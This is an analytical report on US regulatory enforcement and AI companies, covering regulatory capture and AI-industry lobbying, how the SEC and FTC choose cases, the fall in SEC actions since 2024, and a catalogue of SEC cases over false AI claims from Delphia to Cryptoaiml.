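Regulators depend on companies for technical knowledge, and officials who hear mostly from one industry may come to share its assumptions. Carpenter and Moss's book calls this cultural capture, but only if companies deliberately set out to shape officials' thinking, so an expert who persuades a regulator by being right does not count. Cultural capture is hard to measure because officials may not notice it themselves, and nobody has produced numbers for it comparable to those on lobbying.

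Regulatory capture could be a serious problem for AI, because the companies that build the most capable models know far more about them than any agency does. In the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, the technique that alarmed officials came from researchers at Amazon, and Anthropic later promised the government early access to its future models. That access should help officials judge the danger for themselves, but they will still rely on companies to explain much of what they see.

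### What capture would do to a forecast

If capture affects enforcement, connected companies should face slower detection, fewer cases and smaller penalties. The evidence is strongest for fewer cases. A forecaster can adjust for this effect, but the obvious way to calculate the adjustment is wrong.

Suppose 22 percent of SEC inquiries lead to a case, and lobbying cuts a company's chance of facing one by 44.7 percent, as it seems to for banks. The 22 percent is an average that already includes companies that lobby, which Steel found make up about half of those under SEC investigation. The rate would therefore be about 28 percent for companies that don't lobby and 16 percent for those that do. Applying the 44.7 percent cut directly to the average would give 12 percent, which is too low. A forecaster who thinks half of the effect comes from something other than influence would use 19 percent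 for a company that lobbies. So even a fairly large effect should move the estimate only a few points from the average.

Large companies are the ones with lobbyists, but their size also attracts investigators. The companies that investigators picked in the backdating scandal were much larger than the typical likely offender. For a company as large as Meta, the extra attention may cancel out much of the protection that lobbying provides.

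A four-month delay in detection matters little to most forecasts, but it matters more when the misconduct is already old, because the delay uses up part of the five years the SEC has to seek a penalty.

### Lobbying by AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Companies' own lobbying totals also include issues other than AI. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives $17.89 million for Amazon, $13.10 million for Alphabet and $9.36 million for Microsoft. Nvidia spent $4.9 million, seven times as much as in 2024.

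The specialist AI developers spend less on lobbying, but their spending is growing quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). In the second quarter, they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million, while Meta spent nearly $6 million, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. Meta's spending has hardly changed in a year, from $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) to $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026.

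The subjects that companies lobby on matter more than their total spending. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, and met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). That quarter the Commerce Department forced the company to shut off its two newest models, so any influence it had bought was limited. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that AI labs were lobbying on antitrust by the third quarter. Antitrust is closer to enforcement than most of the other subjects.

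Companies also spend on elections. The New York Post reported in September that Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that favors AI regulation, and that some members of Congress suspected the company of wanting rules that would shut out rivals (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Those members suspected the kind of capture Stigler described. A group linked to OpenAI has spent on the other side, and critics of companies that oppose regulation fear corrosive capture.

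Much less is public about hiring than about lobbying, because companies must report their lobbying every quarter but no comparable rule makes them list the people they recruit from the SEC or the FTC. Former SEC staff sometimes have to disclose that they represent a client before the agency. deHaan and colleagues cite a former deputy head of enforcement who left in 2007 and filed such a statement two years later about a case against Bank of America. Similar statements would be a good place to look for AI companies' hires.

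The record so far does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. AI companies are clearly trying to influence policy, and enforcement has moved in the industry's favor in some cases, such as Rytr, arguably harming consumers. But no public evidence shows that lobbying caused the change. The Rytr decision followed from Ferguson's earlier dissent and a White House plan, and the government's treatment of Anthropic in June was not what one would expect from a captured regulator.

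Any link between lobbying and enforcement decisions would be hard to detect. The Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts a company's contacts with an agency about that agency's investigation of it, so the lobbying most relevant to enforcement may never appear in disclosure reports. Stronger evidence would be a closed investigation in which staff had recommended charges, along with records of the company's contacts with the officials who overruled the staff.

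### Selective enforcement

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends a regulator to its purposes. Some people worry about the reverse, selective enforcement, in which officials use the law to punish companies they dislike, for reasons unrelated to how badly those companies behaved. Anthropic made an allegation of this kind when it complained of disproportionate scrutiny by the FTC.

Proving selective enforcement requires a comparison with companies that did the same thing and escaped. It also requires evidence of motive, because an agency that has the resources for only a few cases always leaves some violators alone. The US Supreme Court required both in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), saying that a defendant who claims selective prosecution must show that the policy had a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose, which few defendants manage to do.

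Heavier scrutiny alone is weak evidence that an agency is hostile to a company. Heese and colleagues note that SEC staff might send more letters to politically connected companies simply because connections are a useful sign of risk. Similarly, an agency might look hardest at the AI company with the most powerful model or the most complaints.

Capture and selective enforcement can also occur together, when one company persuades officials to take action against a rival. The bribery cases brought against foreign competitors of local companies before Senate elections may be an example.

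Selective enforcement matters most to forecasts about a named company. Suppose each of four frontier developers has a 10 percent chance of facing a federal case within two years. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one case is 34 percent. If one company then falls out of favor, and its chance rises to 25 percent while the others' chances fall to 5 percent each, the chance of at least one case is 36 percent, almost the same as before. But the disfavored company is now five times as likely as any rival to be the defendant.

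## Which cases an agency brings first

Even an agency free of capture and outside pressure can't pursue every violation it finds, because its staff have limited time. The need to choose explains much of the order in which it brings cases, including why cases against large firms come late.

### Results per hour of work

An agency that wanted the most from its staff would rank possible cases by this score:

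score = chance of winning × value of the result ÷ staff hours

Economists have described prosecutors in similar terms since the 1970s. Regulators probably never calculate such a score, but SEC staff do ask whether investors' losses justify the effort before they open an investigation. "Value" here means whatever the agency's leaders care about, such as money for victims, a warning to other companies or good publicity.

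Suppose an agency could bring either of two cases. In the first, a small company has falsely claimed that its product uses AI, and a few emails prove it. In the second, a frontier developer has released a model after what staff consider inadequate safety testing, and proving that this broke the law would take expert witnesses and a huge number of documents.

| Case | Chance of winning | Value | Staff hours | Score per 1,000 hours |
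|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small company's false claim | 0.9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Large developer's safety practices | 0.4 | 20 | 20,000 | 0.4 |
| The safety case after public attention triples its value | 0.4 | 60 | 20,000 | 1.2 |

The safety case is worth twenty times as much as the false-claim case but takes twenty times as long. It ranks lower because the agency is less likely to win it. The two would rank equally if public attention multiplied the safety case's value by 2.25, and the safety case would go first if attention tripled its value.

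An agency may also reach the safety case even without publicity, because each small case probably adds less than the one before. If each is worth 10 percent less than the last, the ninth scores 0.39 and ranks below the safety case.

The score still overstates the value of large cases because it ignores the harm from losing. If losing the safety case would set a precedent that did damage worth 5, the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.25. Large cases are also hard to staff. Twenty thousand hours is about eleven people working for a year, and an office whose staff are all busy can't start until other work ends.

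### What busy offices drop

If staff time limits enforcement, cases that take more of it to investigate should be rarer. Distance is a rough measure of the time needed, since staff must travel to witnesses. *Do the SEC's enforcement preferences affect corporate misconduct?* (Kedia and Rajgopal, 2011) found that the SEC was more likely to investigate companies near its offices, which the paper describes as consistent with limited resources. Worse behavior doesn't easily explain this, because nearby companies were less likely to have to correct their accounts. However, staff may hear more about local companies. Distance offers little protection to OpenAI or Anthropic, because both have their headquarters in San Francisco, where the SEC has a regional office.

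Bonsall and colleagues measured the strain on staff more directly, by counting each SEC office's open investigations, and then looked at how offices responded when a company corrected its published accounts (*The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). When an office's backlog was one standard deviation above average, which is unusually but not extremely high, the office was 10.4 percent less likely to investigate the company. A similar increase made an investigation 19.4 percent less likely to end in an enforcement action. If the two effects multiply, a company that corrects its accounts when its SEC office has that large a backlog is about 28 percent less likely to face an enforcement action.

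Busy offices continued to investigate companies that had misreported revenue or whose executives had sold a lot of shares, both named priorities of the SEC. But they became less likely to investigate the companies whose shareholders had lost the most, although the SEC had named large losses as a priority too. Those investigations took longer, so they were especially hard to take on when staff were short. The selection rule predicts this for any case whose extra hours outweigh its extra value. An agency's published priorities are therefore a better guide to whether it will bring the cases on the list that take few staff hours than those that take many.

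Shareholders sued less often when the SEC brought fewer cases, so private lawsuits did not make up for the drop in enforcement. Busy offices were also less likely to investigate companies that had recently lobbied the government. Staff shortages may therefore strengthen the protection that lobbying seems to provide, though companies that lobby may also be more expensive to investigate.

The type of lead also affects whether an agency investigates. Holzman, Marshall and Schmidt found in *When are firms on the hot seat?* that offices responded to public events such as lawsuits regardless of how stretched their resources were. For AI companies, a shareholder suit or a corrected filing should therefore predict an investigation more reliably than general suspicion about the industry.

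### What staff get credit for

For years the SEC's most visible result was the number of enforcement actions it filed. Suppose Congress and the newspapers gave the agency the same credit for every action, large or small. Both cases in the example would then have a value of 1, so the false-claim case would still score 0.9 and the safety case would score 0.02. An agency that cared only about the count would never bring the safety case.

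*Reporting Agency Performance* (Velikonja, 2016) examined fifteen years of SEC enforcement and found the agency's count of its actions badly misleading. The SEC reported a record 755 actions for fiscal 2014. Of these, 254 were follow-on proceedings, which are second or third proceedings over the same misconduct, and another 112 concerned companies that had failed to file required reports, which leaves 389. Follow-on proceedings rose from 23 to 34 percent of the total over the study period. Without them, enforcement was about flat between 2002 and 2014, and it shifted toward strict-liability violations, in which the agency doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness.

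One investigation could also produce many actions. In 2014 the SEC looked into John Briner, who had set up twenty mining companies and filed misleading papers to sell their shares. It opened twenty proceedings and counted them as twenty actions. Velikonja found no evidence that the SEC split cases to improve its numbers, and the statute seemed to require the split in Briner's case. Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015) reports that Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's enforcement director, said the agency disagreed with a number of the observations in Velikonja's study.

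The SEC had good reason to care about the total, because its chair cited the 2014 figures when asking Congress for a larger budget. It's less clear that individual lawyers chase easy cases. Kalmenovitz (2019), in *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, matched 3,178 SEC court cases from 2002 to 2017 with the pay and promotion records of the agency's enforcement lawyers. Lawyers filed more cases when a promotion would bring a bigger raise. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of this incentive raised the chance of filing a case by 11 percentage points.

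Lawyers who expect a large raise from a promotion might differ from others in ways that also lead them to file more cases. Kalmenovitz partly addressed this problem by studying the SEC's switch to a new pay system in 2002. The SEC rounded each salary up to the next step, so some lawyers got larger raises than others for reasons unrelated to their work. Those who got larger raises had less to gain from a promotion, and they filed fewer cases.

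The extra effort went into harder cases, those with more defendants, fraud charges or a parallel criminal prosecution. This seems to contradict Velikonja, but the two studies covered different cases. Kalmenovitz used only lawsuits in federal court, because the SEC seldom names the lawyers who handle proceedings before its own judges. All the late-filing cases that raised the total went to those judges, so a lawyer who built a career on easy cases would be mostly missing from the court data.

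Filing a case seems to help a lawyer's career. LeBow College of Business' *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (2022), a summary of the published version of the study, reports that lawyers who had filed an action had a 58.1 percent chance of promotion, compared with 46.4 percent for those who had not. More capable lawyers probably get both more cases and more promotions, so this gap overstates the effect. After adjusting for lawyers' experience and skills, the study found that taking part in a case raised the chance of promotion by only 1.6 to 2.1 percent.

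In the interview published by Leeds School of Business, Marshall reports a slightly different finding, that lawyers' careers depended more on opening investigations than on how they ended. Both findings could be true, since lawyers who open more investigations will usually file more cases. If Marshall is right, staff have a reason to investigate a famous AI company even when they doubt the investigation will lead anywhere. He and his colleagues also found that investigations prompted mainly by analysts, reporters or private lawyers were less likely to end in charges. News that the SEC is investigating a much-criticized AI company should therefore raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of charges by less than the same news about an obscure company that has just corrected its accounts.

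### Fewer cases since 2024

The SEC now files far fewer actions than it did two years ago. The table combines the agency's announcements with Cornerstone Research's counts of actions against public companies and their subsidiaries. Most of the "other" actions concern companies that failed to file required reports.

| Fiscal year | All actions | Standalone | Follow-on | Other | Public companies and subsidiaries |
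|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | 431 | 93 | 59 | About 80 |
| 2025 | 456 | 303 | 69 | 84 | 56 |
| 2026 | 348 | 235 | 113 | 0 | 16 |

The total has fallen by 40 percent from the 583 actions the SEC (2024) announced for fiscal 2024. Standalone actions have fallen by 45 percent. Follow-on proceedings rose in 2026, which hid some of the decline in new cases, as one would expect from Velikonja's argument.

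SEC cases against public companies fell the most, by 71 percent in a year. The previous low since the database began in fiscal 2010 was 37 actions, in 2013 (Randall 2026, *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*). Some decline is normal after a change of leadership, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Activity* (2025), but the 2026 total was well below the totals for earlier years that followed such a change.

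But the 71 percent figure is a poor guide to the current trend. NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%* reports that the SEC filed 93 percent of its fiscal 2025 actions of this kind before its leadership changed in January 2025, which leaves about four for the remaining eight months. The agency then brought five in the first half of fiscal 2026 and eleven in the second. Under the new leadership, cases against public companies have risen from about one every two months to almost two a month. That is still far below the 2024 rate of nearly seven a month, but another 71 percent fall is unlikely.

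#### The agency's reply

When the SEC announced its 2026 results, Chairman Paul Atkins said that enforcement actions and financial remedies "are not the only or most telling measures." The SEC accused its previous leadership, in its statement on the fiscal 2025 results, of using resources to "pursue media headlines and run up numbers." David Woodcock, the enforcement director, described the change in approach as deliberate in a May speech, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net.

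Velikonja's study partly supports Atkins, because the old totals did exaggerate the SEC's activity. But standalone actions, which exclude the repeats, have fallen even more than the total. The SEC also emphasizes that it returned $731 million to investors in fiscal 2026, nearly three times as much as the year before. Much of that money probably came from older cases, so it is a poor measure of how many new ones the agency is bringing.

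The SEC's other explanation is that it has turned to fraud cases, which often take two years or more. Atkins took office in April 2025, so the new cases should start to appear during 2027. If standalone actions have not risen by the end of fiscal 2028, the explanation will look weak. In *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more cases, because the SEC's leaders regard the past year as a starting point and are encouraging staff to open cases that fit their priorities.

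Those priorities include fraud against ordinary investors, for which the SEC formed a working group in 2026. False claims about AI often fit that description, but record-keeping cases no longer fit the priorities. Between fiscal 2022 and the change of leadership, the SEC brought 95 actions against firms that had failed to preserve employees' business messages on unapproved apps, and it collected $2.3 billion in penalties, or about $24 million per action. These were excellent cases in terms of money per hour of work. The new leaders think the cases did nothing for investors, so such cases now have almost no value in the selection rule, though they are no harder to win.

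#### Staff

The SEC has also lost many of the people who bring cases. Its enforcement division had 1,305 employees at the end of fiscal 2024, and 18 percent of that number left over the following year, according to GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. In interviews, 33 of 61 SEC employees said departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or expertise with them. By January 2026 the whole agency had about 4,000 employees, fewer than in any year since 2014.

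Staff losses explain only part of the fall in cases. If standalone actions had fallen by 18 percent, as the division's staff did, the SEC would have filed about 353 in fiscal 2026 instead of 235. By this rough calculation, the departures account for about 40 percent of the decline, and the rest comes from changed priorities, the disruption of a transition and the loss of experienced people. Funding is unlikely to reverse the decline soon. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026) puts enforcement funding at $694 million in 2025, an estimated $607 million in 2026 and a proposed $634 million in 2027.

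The other two agencies are much smaller. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that the FTC had started the fiscal year with about 1,315 employees and would shrink to about 1,100. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has fewer than 1,000. Each covers nearly the whole economy, and the FTC must divide its staff between consumer protection and competition. A long case against a large company occupies a greater share of the FTC's staff than of the SEC's, so the FTC has more reason to finish one such case before starting another.

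AI may ease the shortage. The SEC has a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics ("super intelligence" is the federal government's current name for AI), which WilmerHale expects to detect anomalies earlier and speed up document review. Faster review should help large cases most, because they involve the most documents. If it halved the hours in the safety case, the score would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, almost as high as the small false claim's. But defendants have the same tools and may use them to give the agency more to read.

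### False statements first, harmful conduct later

The selection rule also helps predict which laws an agency will use first. Proving that a company lied takes relatively little work, because staff can compare what it said with what it did. Proving that a practice was unfair takes more work, because the FTC must measure the harm to consumers and weigh it against any benefits. Agencies are therefore likely to start with false statements before moving on to harmful conduct. The FTC's early cases on privacy and data security followed roughly this order.

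The FTC announced its first internet privacy case in August 1998, against GeoCities, which hosted free personal web pages. GeoCities had told its members that it would share their personal information only as they had agreed. According to the FTC, the company let marketers have it anyway. GeoCities settled without paying a penalty. The FTC needed little new law, because it treated a broken promise about data like any other false claim.

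The FTC's case against the drug company Eli Lilly, announced in January 2002, extended deception charges to careless companies, but only those that had promised to be careful. Lilly ran an email service that reminded people to take their medicine, including the antidepressant Prozac. In June 2001 an employee sent all the subscribers a message that showed all 669 of their addresses. Nobody suggested that this was deliberate, but the FTC argued that Lilly's promise of confidentiality was deceptive because the company had not trained and supervised its staff well enough to keep it.

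In June 2005 the FTC dropped that condition. Thieves had used card details stolen from BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of warehouse stores, to make millions of dollars of fraudulent purchases. The FTC charged that the company's weak security was itself unfair, without accusing BJ's of breaking any promise. It was a good case for trying a new theory because banks had records of the fraudulent purchases, which made the harm unusually easy to prove.

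The step from GeoCities to BJ's took almost seven years. The FTC had reason to be wary of using its unfairness power, because Congress had punished it in 1980 for trying to use that power against children's advertising. Congress wrote the present definition of unfairness into law only in 1994. The FTC may also have taken longer because it saw less of the harm at first. Large thefts of customer data were rarer in 1998, and companies seldom had to reveal them before California began requiring it in 2003.

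The courts took even longer to accept the theory. BJ's settled, as nearly all the companies in these cases did, so no judge ruled on whether weak security could be unfair. In August 2015, ten years after the BJ's case, a federal appeals court first agreed that it could, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham.

#### A case that came too early

One exception to this order is the FTC's January 2000 suit against ReverseAuction.com, an auction website that had collected the email addresses of eBay's users and sent those users misleading messages. The FTC charged the company with unfairness as well as deception, five years before BJ's. Two of the five commissioners, Orson Swindle and Thomas Leary, supported the deception charge but objected to the unfairness charge because they did not think the injury was substantial.

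The FTC therefore does not always bring a series of deception cases before it alleges unfairness. But an agency does tend to introduce an untested theory alongside a safer one, so that it can win even if the new theory fails. The FTC relied on unfairness alone only when it had a case with large and measurable losses.

The order applies to legal theories rather than technologies. When a new product appears, an agency can use any theory it has already developed, without starting again with simple lies. The FTC had been bringing unfairness cases over companies' handling of data for 18 years when it charged the pharmacy chain Rite Aid with unfair use of facial recognition in December 2023. That was nine months before its sweep against deceptive AI claims.

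Safety testing by frontier developers has no comparable history, so the easiest case to bring about it would be one over a broken promise. Suppose the developer in the example had publicly committed to running certain tests on its models and then skipped them. The agency would no longer have to prove what adequate testing is, only that the company had misled people about something that mattered to them. If that raised the chance of winning to 0.6 and cut the work to 12,000 hours, the case would score 1.0, ahead of the small false claim even without extra publicity.

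## Securities enforcement on AI

False statements take the least work to prove, and every AI case the SEC has brought has involved one. Since March 2024, the agency has brought at least eleven cases alleging that people or firms lied about their AI or used the promise of AI to attract investors' money. None of the defendants was a large listed company. New cases have become less frequent since the SEC's leadership changed in January 2025, although the new leaders still name AI as a concern.

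### Two small advisers

On March 18, 2024, the SEC announced its first AI washing cases, against Delphia and Global Predictions, two investment advisers that sold automated advice to ordinary investors. Delphia, a Toronto firm, claimed that its machine-learning software used client data to choose investments and promised to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" (SEC, 2024). Delphia had collected some client data but had never used it to invest.

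Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not support the claim. Much of the SEC's case against it did not concern AI. Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024) lists a tax-saving service that did not exist, a claim to have more than $6 billion of assets on the firm's platform, and testimonials from people with undisclosed ties to the chief executive, including a close relative.

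The SEC charged Delphia and Global Predictions under the Investment Advisers Act. It relied on the Act's ban on defrauding clients, on the Marketing Rule, which forbids untrue advertising, and on the Compliance Rule, which requires written procedures for preventing violations. It did not have to prove that either firm meant to deceive anyone. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither admitted wrongdoing. PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for 'AI Washing' Marketing Violations* points out that the advertisements would have broken the Marketing Rule if they had misdescribed any other technology.

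### Startup founders and one listed company

In June 2024 the SEC sued Ilit Raz, the founder of Joonko, a recruitment startup that claimed to use AI to find candidates from underrepresented groups. The SEC (2024) alleged that she defrauded investors of at least $21 million, but the alleged lies were mostly about the business. Raz allegedly invented customers and revenue, then forged bank statements when an investor grew suspicious. Gurbir Grewal, then the enforcement director, called it "an old school fraud using new school buzzwords". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Raz the same day, and its *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud* puts the investments at $27 million.

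The next case, in September 2024, concerned claims about how well the AI itself worked. Kubient sold software meant to detect ad views faked by bots. According to *The First Real Test*, a survey of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Kubient claimed in the documents for its first public share sale that the software had stopped about 300 percent more fraud than its rivals, although the company had analyzed no actual data. The SEC sued the former chief executive, Paul Roberts, who pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day.

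A month later the SEC settled with Rimar, a trading firm whose executives had overstated its AI. Cointelegraph's *SEC settles with trading firm in $4M 'AI-washing' scheme* puts the scheme at $4 million. Seward & Kissel (2024) reports that the chief executive agreed to pay more than $460,000 and stay out of the securities industry for five years, and that a board member paid $60,000.

In January 2025 the SEC charged Presto Automation, the first company with exchange-traded shares that it had charged over claims about AI. Kubient had also been listed, but in that case the agency sued individuals rather than the company. Presto had claimed that its voice software removed the need for people to take orders at fast-food drive-thrus. The SEC alleged that the vast majority of orders needed human help (Holland & Knight, 2025). Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler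 Administration* (2025) lists the charges as failures in the company's public reporting and material misstatements in the sale of securities under Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which requires only negligence. Presto had no established process for checking its reports to the SEC. The agency ordered it to stop violating the law but imposed no penalty. Presto had left the Nasdaq exchange four months earlier (SEC, 2025).

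#### Nate

In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate. The SEC (2025) alleges that he raised over $42 million by falsely claiming that Nate's shopping app used AI to complete online purchases without human involvement. It says this violated Section 17(a) of the Securities Act and Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main federal ban on securities fraud. It wants Saniger to pay penalties, give up the profits and be barred from running a public company.

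Saniger told investors that the app succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time. The government says the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call center placed the orders by hand, handling investors' orders first so that the app would seem to run smoothly. Quinn Emanuel calls this the first AI-disclosure case to head toward trial. Earlier cases ended in settlements or a guilty plea, so no court has yet decided in a contested case how much exaggeration about AI amounts to fraud.

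Manhattan prosecutors indicted Saniger the same day the SEC sued, and he pleaded not guilty. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September 2026. The civil case has moved more slowly because the SEC had to serve him in Spain first. If Saniger is convicted, he might still be pardoned. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, whom a jury had found guilty of misleading investors about his company Nikola's electric trucks.

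### AI as bait

In the remaining cases, AI was mainly a selling point for a scheme. Weil's *Recent SEC and DOJ Enforcement Actions and Charges* (2025) covers Nate and a second case, which the SEC and Virginia prosecutors brought on April 22, 2025, against the founder of PGI Global. The company had raised about $198 million by promising profits from an AI-powered platform for trading crypto and currencies.

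In November 2025 the SEC sued the AI Financial Education Foundation, a purported adviser, over false statements in its Form ADV, which advisers file to describe their business to the agency. A federal court in Colorado entered a default judgment in June 2026 (SEC 2026). In December 2025 the agency sued several fake crypto platforms and "investment clubs" that had taken about $14 million from people drawn in by supposedly AI-generated tips.

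*Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes the most recent case, which involves a fake crypto platform called Cryptoaiml. Two shell entities allegedly impersonated advisers from well-known financial firms in WhatsApp groups, offered AI trading signals that did not exist, and took $12.5 million from more than 300 people.

| Charged | Defendant | Investors' money | Subject of the alleged lie | Result so far |
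|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Delphia | Not stated | Client data in its AI | $225,000 penalty |
| March 2024 | Global Predictions | Not stated | AI forecasts, other services | $175,000 penalty |
| June 2024 | Joonko's founder | $21 million | Customers and revenue | Criminal charges too |
| September 2024 | Kubient's former head | About $33 million | Performance of AI software | Prison term |
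| October 2024 | Rimar, its head and a director | About $4 million | AI trading | Over $520,000 from the two people |
| January 2025 | Presto | Not stated | Orders taken without people | No penalty |
| April 2025 | Nate's founder | $42 million | Purchases made without people | Pending, criminal charges too |
| April 2025 | PGI Global's founder | $198 million | AI trading | Criminal charges too |
| November 2025 | AI Financial Education Foundation | Not stated | Adviser's registration form | Default judgment |
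| December 2025 | Crypto platforms and clubs | About $14 million | AI investment tips | Civil suit |
| About October 2026 | Cryptoaiml | $12.5 million | AI trading signals | Civil suit |

The list is probably incomplete, because so many investment scams now mention AI. Anyone forecasting the number of SEC "AI cases" should first decide whether a crypto scam with AI in its advertising counts. If such scams don't count, the SEC has brought hardly any new AI cases since Nate.

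The sums are small by the standards of the AI industry, with a median of $21 million where the amount is known. How defendants are treated depends more on the kind of lie than on the sum. Advisers that exaggerated in their marketing paid modest penalties, while founders who gave investors invented figures faced prosecutors as well as the SEC. Several of the companies had failed before their cases began. Joonko had shut, Nate had collapsed in 2023, and Presto had lost its listing. Such companies are easier targets than growing ones because they have little money for lawyers and no thriving business for a case to disrupt.

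### Which clock to use

The SEC charged Delphia 55 months after the company began making its false claims in August 2019, and about 16 months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Forecasts differ greatly depending on which interval is used. If false claims about AI agents that can run a business unaided became common in June 2026, the first case would come in October 2027 using the 16-month interval, or in January 2031 using the 55-month interval.

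A forecaster estimating when the SEC will first act against a new practice should use the shorter interval, which starts when the practice spreads. The 55-month interval measures how long one firm went uncharged, and for most of that time few investors were choosing advisers because of their AI.

The 16 months between ChatGPT's release and the charges slightly understate how long the SEC took. Its examiners, who inspect advisers routinely, had already found the problem at Delphia, and the firm admitted in July 2021 that it had not used any client data. ChatGPT can't have started that inquiry, but it probably made the case more attractive to bring and publicize. Delphia corrected its brochure in 2021 but kept making similar claims elsewhere until August 2023, which strengthened the SEC's case. Global Predictions is better evidence of the SEC's speed, because it registered as an adviser only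 in August 2023 and the SEC charged it seven months later.

Forecasts about a particular company are better timed from when its claims came into doubt than from when it first made them. The time from the first false claim to the charges was seven months for Global Predictions, 16 for the AI Financial Education Foundation, about 49 for Kubient and 72 for Nate, a range too wide to be much use. The time from exposure varies less. The SEC sued Joonko's founder about a year after an investor extracted a confession, charged Delphia 32 months after its admission to examiners, and sued Nate's founder 34 months after a news article questioned the company's AI. If a case comes at all, one to three years after exposure is a reasonable range.

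Long delays can also prevent the SEC from seeking penalties. Because of the five-year limit, by April 2025 it was too late to seek them for anything Saniger had said before April 2020.

### Why no large company yet

The SEC has not brought an AI case against a very large company, and Presto is the closest it has come. A criminal case comes closer. In April 2026, Brooklyn prosecutors indicted officers of iLearningEngines, including Harish Chidambaran, the lead defendant, who ran the company. It claimed to sell AI-driven business automation and had joined Nasdaq in 2024 through a SPAC merger that valued it at more than $1 billion. Quinn Emanuel describes the alleged lies as being about the company's finances and mentions no SEC case alongside the indictment.

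The scarcity of listed companies among the SEC's AI cases is weak evidence that the agency is reluctant to charge big companies over AI, because it charges few listed companies over anything. They and their subsidiaries accounted for about 19 percent of standalone actions in fiscal 2024 and 7 percent in fiscal 2026. If the first rate had applied to the six AI cases up to January 2025 and the second to the five since then, the expected number involving listed companies would be 1.5, and the chance of finding none would be about 20 percent (0.81⁶ × 0.93⁵). The actual number is one if Presto counts and zero otherwise.

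Large companies are also harder to charge because they usually have some AI, so the dispute is about whether they exaggerated. A false statement must matter to investors, too. Nate's whole business depended on its AI working, whereas an inflated claim about one AI product might barely affect the value of a company that sells hundreds.

Securities law still applies to companies of any size. In December 2021, Nikola agreed to pay $125 million over claims about its technology. Its founder had promoted the technology with a video of a truck that appeared to drive but was rolling downhill. An AI company that staged a similar demonstration would have no obvious defense.

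### From Gensler to Woodcock

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, addressed AI through rulemaking and warnings as well as enforcement cases. In July 2023 the agency proposed a rule that would have required advisers to remove or neutralize conflicts of interest created by their predictive software. Late that year it sent advisers questions about their use of AI. In January 2024 it warned investors that "bad actors might use catchy AI-related buzzwords" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The SEC announced its first cases two months later, and Grewal used the announcement to caution listed companies too.

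The SEC withdrew the proposed rule in June 2025, after its leadership changed, but it remained interested in AI fraud. In February 2025 it had replaced its crypto and cyber unit with the Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, whose remit expressly includes fraud involving AI. In April it sued Nate's founder. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results* notes that the agency singled out that case in its later report on the year.

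Weil's May 2025 conclusion that the new administration was firmly targeting AI washing now looks too strong. The SEC filed the Nate case less than three months after the inauguration, so staff must have done most of the work under Gensler. The filing shows that the new leaders were willing to finish such a case, but it is weaker evidence that they would start one. On the list above, the SEC brought six AI cases in the ten months to mid-January 2025 and five in the nearly 23 months since.

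David Woodcock became enforcement director in May 2026 and promised to go "back to basics", meaning fraud in share offerings, accounting and disclosure. The SEC also created a post that covers both AI and examinations. *By creating a new AI and exams position* (Nicodemus, 2026) suggests this may signal more Marketing Rule cases, which is plausible because examiners found the problem at Delphia. A plan announced in October to examine financial firms' use of AI is less relevant. Law360's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks* says the plan is meant to protect against cyberattacks and doesn't mention false claims.

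On October 30, 2026, Woodcock told Reuters that the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reported that shares in big technology companies had fallen that week as the companies revealed how much they were spending on AI. Woodcock did not want to stand in the way of innovation but wanted investors to "know what they're getting into", and said that where companies fail to make accurate disclosures, "then enforcement will be present". Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that staff are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, and for scams that use AI to fool people on social media.

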